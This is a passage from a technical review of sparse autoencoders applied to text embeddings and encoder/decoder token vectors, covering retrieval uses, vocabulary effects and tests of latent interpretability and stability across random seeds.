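averaging: e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

last token: e = hₙ

Encoder models generally use the first two, and decoder models often use the last token. Averaging also works for a decoder, but unless the model receives the text twice, the average includes early tokens' vectors, which lack the context that follows.

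Developers fine-tune the model on texts that belong together, such as a question q and a passage d⁺ that answers it. In contrastive training, the model learns to give this passage a higher similarity s to the question than other passages have:

loss = −log( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) )

The sum covers all the passages, and the constant τ sets how much small differences matter. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right passage has a similarity of 0.8, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The loss is 0.32. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.05, while lowering the 0.3 to 0.1 instead barely changes it. Contrastive training therefore favors features that separate similar texts and does little to preserve details that don't help with this, such as punctuation.

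### What averaging keeps and loses

If each token's vector is a weighted sum of dictionary directions, the average vector is a sum of the same directions, each weighted by its average value over the text. For example, a 100-token text might contain these three features:

| Feature | Where it is active | Average value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy as a topic | All 100 tokens, at 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
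| The star Vega | One token, at 6 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Comma | Eight tokens, at 2 | 0.16 | 2 |

An SAE trained on averages should find the topic easily but could miss the name Vega, which contributes less to the average than the commas do. Even if the SAE found Vega, it could not show where the name occurred in the text.

Averaging can also lose information about which features belong together. A review that praises the acting and criticises the plot contains the same four features as one that does the reverse. The averages differ only if the model has already combined the features, for example into "praised acting". Two-way attention makes combining them easier because the vector at "acting" can include a verdict that comes later in the sentence.

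A [CLS] vector combines information from the tokens through attention rather than plain averaging, so a single important word can have a large effect on it. But it is still one vector for the whole text, so an SAE trained on it gives each latent only one value per text.

### Latents for topics and types of claim

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on OpenAI text-embedding-3-small embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and, separately, 153,000 machine learning abstracts. The study shows what features an SAE can extract from text embeddings, but it can't support a claim about encoders or decoders specifically, because OpenAI has not disclosed which type the embedding model is.

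Many latents represent topics, such as the cosmic microwave background or sparsity in neural networks. Others represent a way of writing, such as humor, or a type of claim, such as a critique of a theory. The critique latent responds to abstracts on different subjects. Its strongest examples include "What if string theory has no de Sitter vacua?" and an abstract that rules out one version of primordial black holes as dark matter. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* similarly reports latents for semantic, syntactic and pragmatic categories in E5 sentence embeddings.

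Some latents still depend on a particular word. O'Neill and colleagues list "Gibbs Sampling and Variants" among their perfectly interpretable latents, but two of its three strongest examples concern the Gibbs algorithm and Gibbs distributions, which are different things with the same name.

The astronomy SAE explained 77% of the variance in the embeddings with 3,072 latents, 16 of them active, and 91% with 12,288 latents, 128 of them active. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of active latents. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by only 8% to 12%.

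The researchers also looked for "feature families", groups of one general latent and several more specific ones that tend to occur with it. They counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same abstract, kept the strongest links that formed a tree, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent (the parent) to the rarer one. In the two smaller astronomy SAEs, the specific latents occurred with their parent about 11 times as often as with each other. In the machine learning SAEs, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the parent is always the more frequent latent, and frequent latents occur more often with other latents in general.

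To calculate the automated interpretability score, the researchers tested each latent's description on six new abstracts, three of which activated the latent. The median correlation was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. A related workshop paper, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, reports that embedding SAEs score higher than SAEs trained on language model activations.

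This does not necessarily mean that the embeddings contain cleaner features, because recognising an abstract's topic is easier than predicting a latent's value at each word, and random abstracts make easy negative examples. The two sets of abstracts also produced very different scores with the same embedding model and method, so a difference between two studies could come from the texts alone.

O'Neill and colleagues also used latents to edit search queries. For 50 queries in each field, they removed one active latent and strengthened an unrelated one. A language model acting as judge then compared the old and new search results and chose from five options which concept had changed. For edits that kept a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original query, the judge was right about 20% more often than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. The edits therefore change the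 results recognisably, although a judge choosing from five options doesn't need a very precise change.

### Preserving the order of search results

A small reconstruction error can change a search engine's ranking or leave it intact, depending on the error's direction. Suppose a query is (1, 0) and two passages are (0.80, 0.60) and (0.75, 0.66). The first passage ranks higher, with a score of 0.80 against 0.75. If an SAE's reconstruction lowers the first passage's first coordinate by 0.1, that passage drops to second place. An error of the same size in its second coordinate doesn't affect the ranking.

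Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, therefore added a retrieval loss. For each query, they converted its similarities to 16 passages into probabilities and penalised the SAE if the reconstructed embeddings produced different probabilities. They worked mainly with BGE-base, an encoder model, and 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset. They repeated the experiment on MiniCPM-Embedding, which comes from a family of decoder models. They don't specify its attention mask, so it could be an ordinary decoder or a converted one.

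They measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives a query 1 point if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The table shows the share of each model's original MRR that remained when they searched with reconstructed embeddings or directly with the latents.

| Active latents | BGE, reconstructed (%) | BGE, latents (%) | MiniCPM, reconstructed (%) | MiniCPM, latents (%) |
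|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 83 | 75 | 83 | 51 |
| 64 | 89 | 85 | 90 | 69 |
| 128 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 78 |

The reconstructions preserved search quality about equally well for both models. Searching with the latents worked better for BGE, but this is weak evidence that encoder models have an advantage. MiniCPM's embeddings have three times as many dimensions as BGE's, and Kang and colleagues suggest this is why they need more active latents.

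With 128 active latents, searching BGE's latents gave an MRR of 0.331 when the SAE was trained with the retrieval loss, compared with 0.276 when it was trained only to reconstruct. However, a dictionary trained with this loss describes the parts of the embedding that matter for search and may neglect the rest. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, also combined reconstruction with a contrastive loss, mainly to make embeddings more efficient to search. They found fewer dead latents than in an ordinary SAE.

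Labelling the latents is harder because each has only one value per text. Kang and colleagues embedded increasingly long prefixes of a text and recorded how the latent changed as each word was added. But BGE treats every prefix as a complete text, so a word's measured effect doesn't reflect how later words would change its meaning. The resulting labels are often vague. The latent labelled "health, nutrition, immune, disease, metabolism" is among the most active on a question about eucalyptus. Another combines tennis courts with judges and is active on a passage about divorce lawyers, so it seems to respond to the word "court" in either sense.

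Edits to the embeddings changed the search results. For the query "What is the primary focus of a university education?", strengthening a latent for jobs raised the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three, and strengthening one for learning raised the number of learning-related passages from three to five. In another test, strengthening each query's most active latent in the passages already known to be relevant raised MRR to 1.0, the maximum. This shows that the edits can control the ranking, but not that they improve search, because in a real search the relevant passages aren't known in advance.

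### Readable latents and accurate reconstructions

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) studied SimLM, an encoder model for passage search. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, without a retrieval loss, on its embeddings of the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million queries. They also ran an intruder test like the earlier one for sparse word vectors. In this version, a language model had to pick out one random passage mixed with nine that strongly activate a latent, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

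| Active latents | Variance explained (%) | MRR retained (%) | Intruders found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 81 | 80 | 86 |
| 64 | 85 | 84 | 81 |
| 128 | 89 | 90 | 76 |

Increasing the number of active latents made search results more accurate but made the latents less coherent. The rank correlation between the original and reconstructed results was above 0.92 in every setting. Rank correlation can stay high even when the top few passages change order, so the drop in MRR is more relevant to users.

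For the SAE with 32 active latents, Park and colleagues tested whether people could use the latents' descriptions. Given the descriptions and strengths of a passage's latents, people picked the passage out of ten candidates 94% of the time. The other nine were random passages, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. People also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher, with at least 90% accuracy. They could read both the passages and the descriptions, so their accuracy may partly reflect their own judgement of relevance.

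In an encoder model's embedding of the query "when does the fall start", one latent covers several meanings of "fall", while others cover October weather, solstices and equinoxes. A search based on the latents found the right passage, but a search based on matching words ranked a passage about falling objects higher. The intended meaning could therefore be recovered from a combination of latents, but not from the "fall" latent alone.

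### Coding the tokens before pooling

The studies described so far pool the token vectors first and then decompose the result. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) decomposed the token vectors before pooling. They trained SAEs on token vectors from the search encoders Contriever, Nomic and GTE-ModernColBERT. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token. To represent a text, they summed each latent's values over all tokens and took the square root of each sum.

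The search then uses BM25, a classical formula that compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight, with latents in place of words. In the Vega example, the sums are 100 for astronomy and 6 for Vega, and their square roots are 10 and 2.4. If one text in 10 activates the astronomy latent and one in 10,000 activates the Vega latent, BM25's rarity weights are about 2.2 and 9.2, so a feature that almost disappeared in the average can substantially affect the result.

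This method found relevant texts better than the models' own embeddings did for both Contriever and Nomic, the two models that normally use a single vector. The advantage was larger on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the limits of single-vector search. The strongest single-vector models find under 10% of the relevant texts on LIMIT, while BM25 on ordinary words finds over 95%. Both methods use the same model weights, so the token vectors must contain useful information that the usual comparison of embeddings doesn't capture. Pooling is the most likely reason, but BM25's weighting of rare features could account for some of the gain.

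*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* also builds text representations from SAE latents, using the hidden states of a general language model that reads the text. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* found that such representations can group texts by approach to reasoning, unlike ordinary semantic embeddings. A possible explanation is that contrastive training for search neglects properties unrelated to relevance, but the models also differ in other ways.

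### The vocabulary as a sparse code

Encoder models can also produce a sparse code without an SAE. SPLADE, a search method first built on BERT, uses the model's masked-prediction head, which scores every vocabulary entry at each position. The weight of vocabulary entry j in a text is

wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + ReLU(vᵢⱼ))

where vᵢⱼ is the score for entry j at position i. The formula removes negative scores, compresses large ones, and keeps the highest value over all positions. A query and a passage match to the extent that they have high weights for the same entries.

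A text can have weights for words it doesn't contain. Suppose a passage contains "uterus" but not "womb", and the head gives "womb" a score of 2.5 at "uterus". The passage then has a weight of log(1 + 2.5) = 1.25 for "womb". If the query's weight for "womb" is 1.95, the word adds 1.95 × 1.25 = 2.44 to the match score between the query and the passage.

SPLADE needs no automated labelling because each entry in its output corresponds to a vocabulary word. But developers train the whole model for search, with a penalty that keeps most word weights at zero, so the weights show which words the trained model uses for matching, not which features BERT already had.

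In SPLARE, Formal and colleagues replace SPLADE's vocabulary with SAE latents and keep its pooling method. They use an existing SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B. Because SPLARE takes latents from every position, they turned on two-way attention in Llama and briefly trained it to predict masked tokens, so the results are evidence about a converted decoder.

SPLARE and SPLADE both scored 52.9 on English search when built on the same converted Llama and trained on English data. SPLARE scored 2.0 points higher on multilingual search, 1.9 higher on medical texts and 2.2 higher on legal texts. It scored 2.2 points lower on code, where its latents were often too general, and 5.9 lower on chemistry. SAE latents therefore seem more useful where different words express the same idea, particularly across languages, than where exact terms matter.

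The SAE stayed frozen during this training, which Formal and colleagues argue keeps its latents interpretable. However, the labels come from the original Llama with causal attention. Two-way attention and fine-tuning change the vectors the SAE receives, so a latent could now respond to something else. For a Tamil question about Indian deaths under British rule, the top latents include sensible ones for India, colonial powers and casualties, but also one for "corporate structure and business dynamics". Collecting new examples from the fine-tuned model would show whether the old labels still fit.

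### Why ModernBERT falls behind BERT

For the same Tamil question, SPLADE's strongest entries include "Indian", "indian", "India" and "india". In *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?*, Geng and Yang (2026) identify such duplication as the reason ModernBERT does worse than the much older BERT in SPLADE. ModernBERT distinguishes upper and lower case, while the usual BERT converts everything to lower case. A model with separate entries for "Token" and "token" has to learn that they should match.

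The table gives average nDCG@10 scores, out of 100, on BEIR, a collection of search tests. The score is higher when relevant texts are ranked near the top. The last column shows scores after Geng and Yang gave each model lowercase BERT's vocabulary.

| Model | Single-vector search | SPLADE | SPLADE, lowercase input | SPLADE, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, lowercase | 42.1 | 50.6 | – | – |
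| ModernBERT-base | 44.2 | 47.7 | 46.8 | 52.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | – | 48.0 | 48.7 | 50.4 |
| BERT-base, case-sensitive | – | 10.6 | 27.8 | 50.2 |

ModernBERT is better than BERT at single-vector search, so its representations are not generally worse. Lowercasing the input did not help, probably because the tokenizer then breaks up familiar words, splitting "Halloween", for example, into "hall", "ow" and "een". More masked-prediction training with the old vocabulary did not help either.

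To change the vocabulary, the researchers kept the 56% of entries that ModernBERT already had. They built each new entry's embedding from those of similar known words, then briefly trained only the embeddings. They also shifted the output scores so that SPLADE started with a moderate number of active entries. Without this shift, the final score fell from 52.4 to 48.8. But a simpler version with the new vocabulary, no extra masked-prediction training and no shift still reached 50.7, three points above the original ModernBERT, so the vocabulary explains much of the gap.

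Case sensitivity alone can't explain the results, because case-sensitive BERT scored only 10.6 before the change, far below ModernBERT, which is also case-sensitive. BERT's training probably failed for an additional reason, such as badly scaled output scores.

The result gives SAE researchers a reason not to judge an encoder model by a single sparse code. An SAE could learn one latent for both "Token" and "token", because it doesn't have a fixed entry for each. An easy way to test whether SAEs on ModernBERT do this is to change only the case of a word and compare its latents.

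### Pooling without two-way attention

SAEs trained on the embeddings of encoder models often find broad, meaningful latents, but these could come from pooling rather than two-way attention. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Beyond Token Scale* by varying the pooling within a single decoder model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They trained each SAE on layer 21, with 65,536 latents and the same billion tokens of text. The token-level SAEs reconstruct individual token vectors, while the "Mean-Chunk" SAE reconstructs the average vector of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens.

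They then sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE and collected ten strong examples of each latent from different documents. A latent counted as high-level if at least six examples shared a meaning that a simple rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation mark, couldn't explain. This was true of 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents and 17.2% of those in a standard BatchTopK SAE. The causal mask was the same in both cases, so pooling can double the share of high-level latents without two-way attention.

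Pooling also made some latents less dependent on particular words. The researchers looked for latents that detect backtracking, where a text abandons one plan for another, and then removed cue words such as "wait" from the test passages. The Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66% of the cases, compared with under 5% for the token-level SAEs. On the original reasoning passages, with the cue words intact, one of the token-level SAEs had the best detection rate.

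A third version, "Cross-Chunk", predicts the average vector of a neighbouring passage from the same document. Qwen processes the two passages separately, so the SAE can predict the vector only from what the passages have in common. This objective resembles the contrastive training of embedding models. In a test of matching passages from the same document that share few words, Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

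An unavoidable difference in text length complicates the comparison. Each SAE uses about 128 active latents per vector, but a vector represents one token in the first case and up to 512 in Mean-Chunk. Mean-Chunk therefore has to describe much more text with the same number of latents, which by itself favors general features over details.

Wang and colleagues did not test an encoder model, so two-way attention could still have a benefit beyond that of averaging. Training token-level and Mean-Chunk SAEs on both the encoder and the decoder of an Ettin pair would measure the two effects separately. Averaging should narrow the gap between the models for topics, because most positions in a decoder can represent the topic. The encoder should keep a clearer advantage when the end of a passage changes the meaning of its beginning, as when a review opens with praise that turns out to be sarcastic.

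## Tests of whether the features are real and repeatable

A latent with a clear description can still be misleading. The examples used to write the description may come from too narrow a set of texts, a dictionary of random directions might have scored just as well, or a second SAE trained from different random starting weights might not contain the latent. Researchers can test for each of these problems, and until they do, a measured difference between encoder and decoder models is only weak evidence that the models differ.

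### Examples from a narrow corpus

Most descriptions of a latent are based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much those texts depend on the corpus. They computed BERT-base's final-layer [CLS] vectors for about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For a given coordinate, they read the ten sentences from each source with the highest values. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from three of the sources suggest three different meanings.

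| Source | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia question-answering text | They describe an event and begin with its date |
| Novels | A character takes out an object |

The researchers also judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the sources. Finding a pattern in a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction means anything, since random directions produce such patterns about as often.

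Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the shape of BERT's vector space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. Suppose song questions on Quora lie near (3, 2), dated events on Wikipedia near (3, −2), and all other sentences closer to the origin. The first coordinate is then highest for song questions on Quora and for dated events on Wikipedia.

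Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as each coordinate increased. This happened for 23% to 30% of token-coordinate pairs within a single source, and about 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four sources. If the sources were unrelated, about 0.06% of pairs would do so.

The study did not test SAE latents, which are more selective than coordinates because they are zero on most text. But the risk remains for latents that researchers have examined in only one kind of text, such as those Kerrigan and colleagues found in news articles. A good test is to write a latent's description from one corpus and use it to predict activations, including weak ones, in another. A comparison of an encoder with a decoder should also use the same mix of texts for both, or the descriptions may differ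 only because the examples do.

A latent's description can also fit every example and still cover texts that don't activate the latent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 examples of each latent, had it write ten similar texts, and measured how many of these activated the latent. In an SAE with about a million latents on the decoder model Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for other real examples, so poor text quality does not explain the failures.

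This test would need longer examples for encoder models. Tian and colleagues shorten each example to ten tokens on either side of the active token and drop any latent that no longer activates on its shortened examples. In an encoder, this filter would tend to remove latents that depend on distant later words.

### Random dictionaries that score well

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three baselines that keep some of their random starting weights:

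- The frozen SAE decoder keeps its random dictionary directions, and only the SAE encoder learns.
- The frozen SAE encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to, while its thresholds and dictionary directions are learned.
- The soft-frozen SAE decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.

The main results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents per token.

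| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores come from different baselines. The probing score comes from an SAE with frozen directions and the editing score from a soft-frozen one. The researchers suggest that the size of the dictionary explains the probing result, since some of its 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

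The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random, because training can turn its directions toward features. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

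Each editing score is the average of two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The baselines with fully frozen directions scored only slightly higher, at 0.55 to 0.59. In the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test can barely distinguish them from the baselines.

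Trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so training can help. However, a high score is not very informative until a researcher subtracts what a random dictionary would achieve.

Subtracting the frozen baseline's score could reverse a comparison between an encoder and a decoder. Suppose an SAE has a probing accuracy of 0.80 on an encoder and 0.75 on a decoder, while frozen baselines on the same models reach 0.76 and 0.66. The encoder's vectors are easier to classify, but training the dictionary added more accuracy on the decoder (0.09, compared with 0.04). The concept-removal experiments of Garg and colleagues would likewise need random dictionaries as controls for their SAEs.

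The researchers also tested whether SAEs can find features known to exist. They created artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some frequent and many rare. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Gemma and Llama are both decoder models. The only encoder in the study is the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The researchers compared trained and random SAEs on this encoder by looking at the images that activated each latent. Some latents in the trained SAEs were clearer, but many were ambiguous. The study did not test a text encoder, so it is unclear how much better a trained SAE would be than a random one on BERT.

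### SAEs on untrained transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 that still had its random starting weights. Many latents had high automated interpretability scores, as Heap and colleagues found for other random transformers in 2025. This is probably because even an untrained transformer gives different tokens different vectors, so a latent can respond to a single word or word fragment, which is easy to describe.

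In the closest test on an encoder, by contrast, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and found no latents that matched biological concepts. The two results are compatible because the identity of a word is enough to describe a text latent, while recognising a binding site takes more than the identity of an amino acid. An untrained BERT, which is also a text model, would therefore probably behave more like the untrained GPT-2 than like the shuffled ESM-2.

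An untrained encoder is an important control for the "bank" test. Even before training, its attention mixes later words into the vector at "bank", so a latent could separate "The bank was steep" from "The bank was closed" without representing either sense. To be convincing, a latent would need to separate the two senses on clue words that the researcher did not use to choose it, and do so clearly better than latents from the untrained model.

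### Retraining the SAE

An SAE starts from random weights, and a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary for the same language model. EleutherAI, a research group, compared two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one feed-forward part of Pythia-160M. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder weights each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of its match, and found that 53% met this test. *Position* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should prioritize this consistency and proposes a standard measure of how closely dictionaries from different runs agree.

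To measure the consistency of individual latents, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They then checked how often each latent's direction reappeared in the other SAEs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions of stable and unstable latents depend on the type of SAE.

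| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained (%) | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

The stable latents are strong evidence that these SAEs learn something. Suppose two latents each kept a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated starting directions, as the soft-frozen baseline allows, and the remaining component of each pointed towards the same feature. Their cosine with each other would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Latents that reach 0.7 must have moved much further from their starting points. In the untrained GPT-2, the stable share collapsed, so this test revealed a problem that the interpretability scores did not.

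Descriptions of unstable latents also contained the word "substring" more often than those of stable latents (39% versus 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%). If one SAE on BERT has more latents for word fragments than one on GPT-2, the difference could therefore disappear with another seed. Removing unstable latents damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity.

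The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so training for longer did not eliminate them. The share varied by layer, from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10. Comparing an encoder and a decoder at different depths could therefore make a difference between layers look like a difference between the models.

The individual directions of unstable latents rarely reappear across runs, but together these latents occupy much the same region of the activation space each time, so they are not just noise. Two maps can likewise describe the same field using different axes. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs consistently found the other 80 features. Each direction they learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the plane itself was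 much more consistent.

If an encoder latent has no counterpart in a decoder, a researcher should also check whether a group of decoder latents covers the same region. Otherwise two descriptions of the same information could look like two different sets of features.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested only decoder models (GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B). The evidence on encoders comes from vision models. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs for each of three combinations of layer and dictionary size in DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent, separately removed its match in another SAE, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first latent.

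Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. The lowest rate came from the middle of DINOv2, where an average of 552 latents were active on each vector. The highest came from a later layer with 76 active latents and a dictionary half the size. Attention in both directions evidently doesn't guarantee repeatable latents. The settings differ in too many ways to show what determines the rate.

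### Retraining the language model

The studies of SAE seeds keep the language model fixed. Training the language model again can produce a model that represents the same information in different coordinates. An SAE trained on the first model may then fail on the second, even if both models have learned the same features.

If the copies differ only by a rotation, a researcher can undo it with a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Let A and B be tables of activations from the two models, with one row for each token of the same text. The method finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises

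‖BR − A‖²

R preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't make unrelated activations agree by stretching some directions and shrinking others. The singular value decomposition BᵀA = UΣVᵀ gives R = UVᵀ.

In two dimensions, the calculation reduces to two sums. Suppose the models produce these activations, and the researcher fits the rotation on only the first two tokens.

| Token | Model A | Model B | Model B after rotation |
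|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| 3, not used for the fit | (−2, −1) | (−0.4, −2.2) | (−2, −1) |

Before the rotation, an SAE latent from model A with the direction (1, 0) gives token 1 in model B a value of 1.2 instead of 2. A latent with the direction (0, 1) gives it 1.6 instead of 0. With a₁ and a₂ as the coordinates in model A, and b₁ and b₂ as those in model B, the sums are

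c = Σ(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3

s = Σ(a₂b₁ − a₁b₂) = −3.2 − 0.8 = −4

Dividing c and s by √(c² + s²) = 5 gives the cosine and sine of the best angle, 0.6 and −0.8, a clockwise turn of 53 degrees. The rotation sends (b₁, b₂) to (0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂, −0.8b₁ + 0.6b₂). It also puts the third token in the right place, which is evidence that the models differ by a rotation.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested SAEs on nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. An SAE from one version usually failed on the others. Its explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers, where a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. Applying a rotation fitted on one batch of activations raised the range to 0.85–0.99. The fitted rotations looked like random ones, so the models shared no particular coordinates.

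An SAE can reconstruct activations well after the rotation even if some of its latents do not carry over. In a much smaller transformer that McCann also studied, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance even in random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Much of the improvement could therefore come from aligning the directions in which activations vary most. A stricter test is whether the same latent is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, so the latents' behavior transferred only partly.

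One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When he trained a separate SAE on each model, at least 99% of latents in the intermediate layers had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, with no rotation applied. Random rotation of the features should have left these cosines near zero. The matches may have arisen because the SAEs started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that most directions in one SAE were still close to their starting points after 10% of training. Giving each SAE its own starting weights would show whether this is the cause.

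The rotation result may not carry over to BERT. In a pre-norm model, the next layer's weights can absorb layer normalisation's learned gains, but in BERT the gains rescale each coordinate of the residual stream, so rotating the stream would generally change what the model computes. BERT's outlier coordinates could also distort the fit, just as they can distort an SAE's training. Researchers should therefore scale these coordinates down before fitting the rotation, then test it on new text.

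### Separating model differences from seed differences

An Ettin encoder and decoder of the same size have vectors of the same length and use the same tokenizer, so a researcher could fit a rotation between them directly. Suppose 45% of the encoder's latents then have a counterpart in the decoder. If two encoders trained from different seeds share 80% of their latents, the encoder and decoder probably differ in what they represent. But if the two encoders share only 48%, the change of seed alone could account for almost all of the mismatch.

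Tests need to vary the random seeds of both the SAEs and the language models. Training several SAEs on one encoder and one decoder would show how much the dictionaries vary, but the result could still be peculiar to those two models. The difference in structural locality between ESM-2 and RITA held with SAEs trained from different starting weights, so it is not an accident of one dictionary, though it could still be an accident of how one of the language models was trained. Training each language model several times takes far more compute, so the small Ettin sizes would be the practical place to start.

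A rotation could also help test the effect of later context, as could a dictionary shared between the two models. Rotating the decoder's vectors cannot add information about later words, so the error in predicting the encoder's vectors from them should be larger at words whose meaning depends on what follows. To attribute that error to attention direction, the researcher would have to show that it exceeds the error in predicting one encoder's vectors from another's at the same words.
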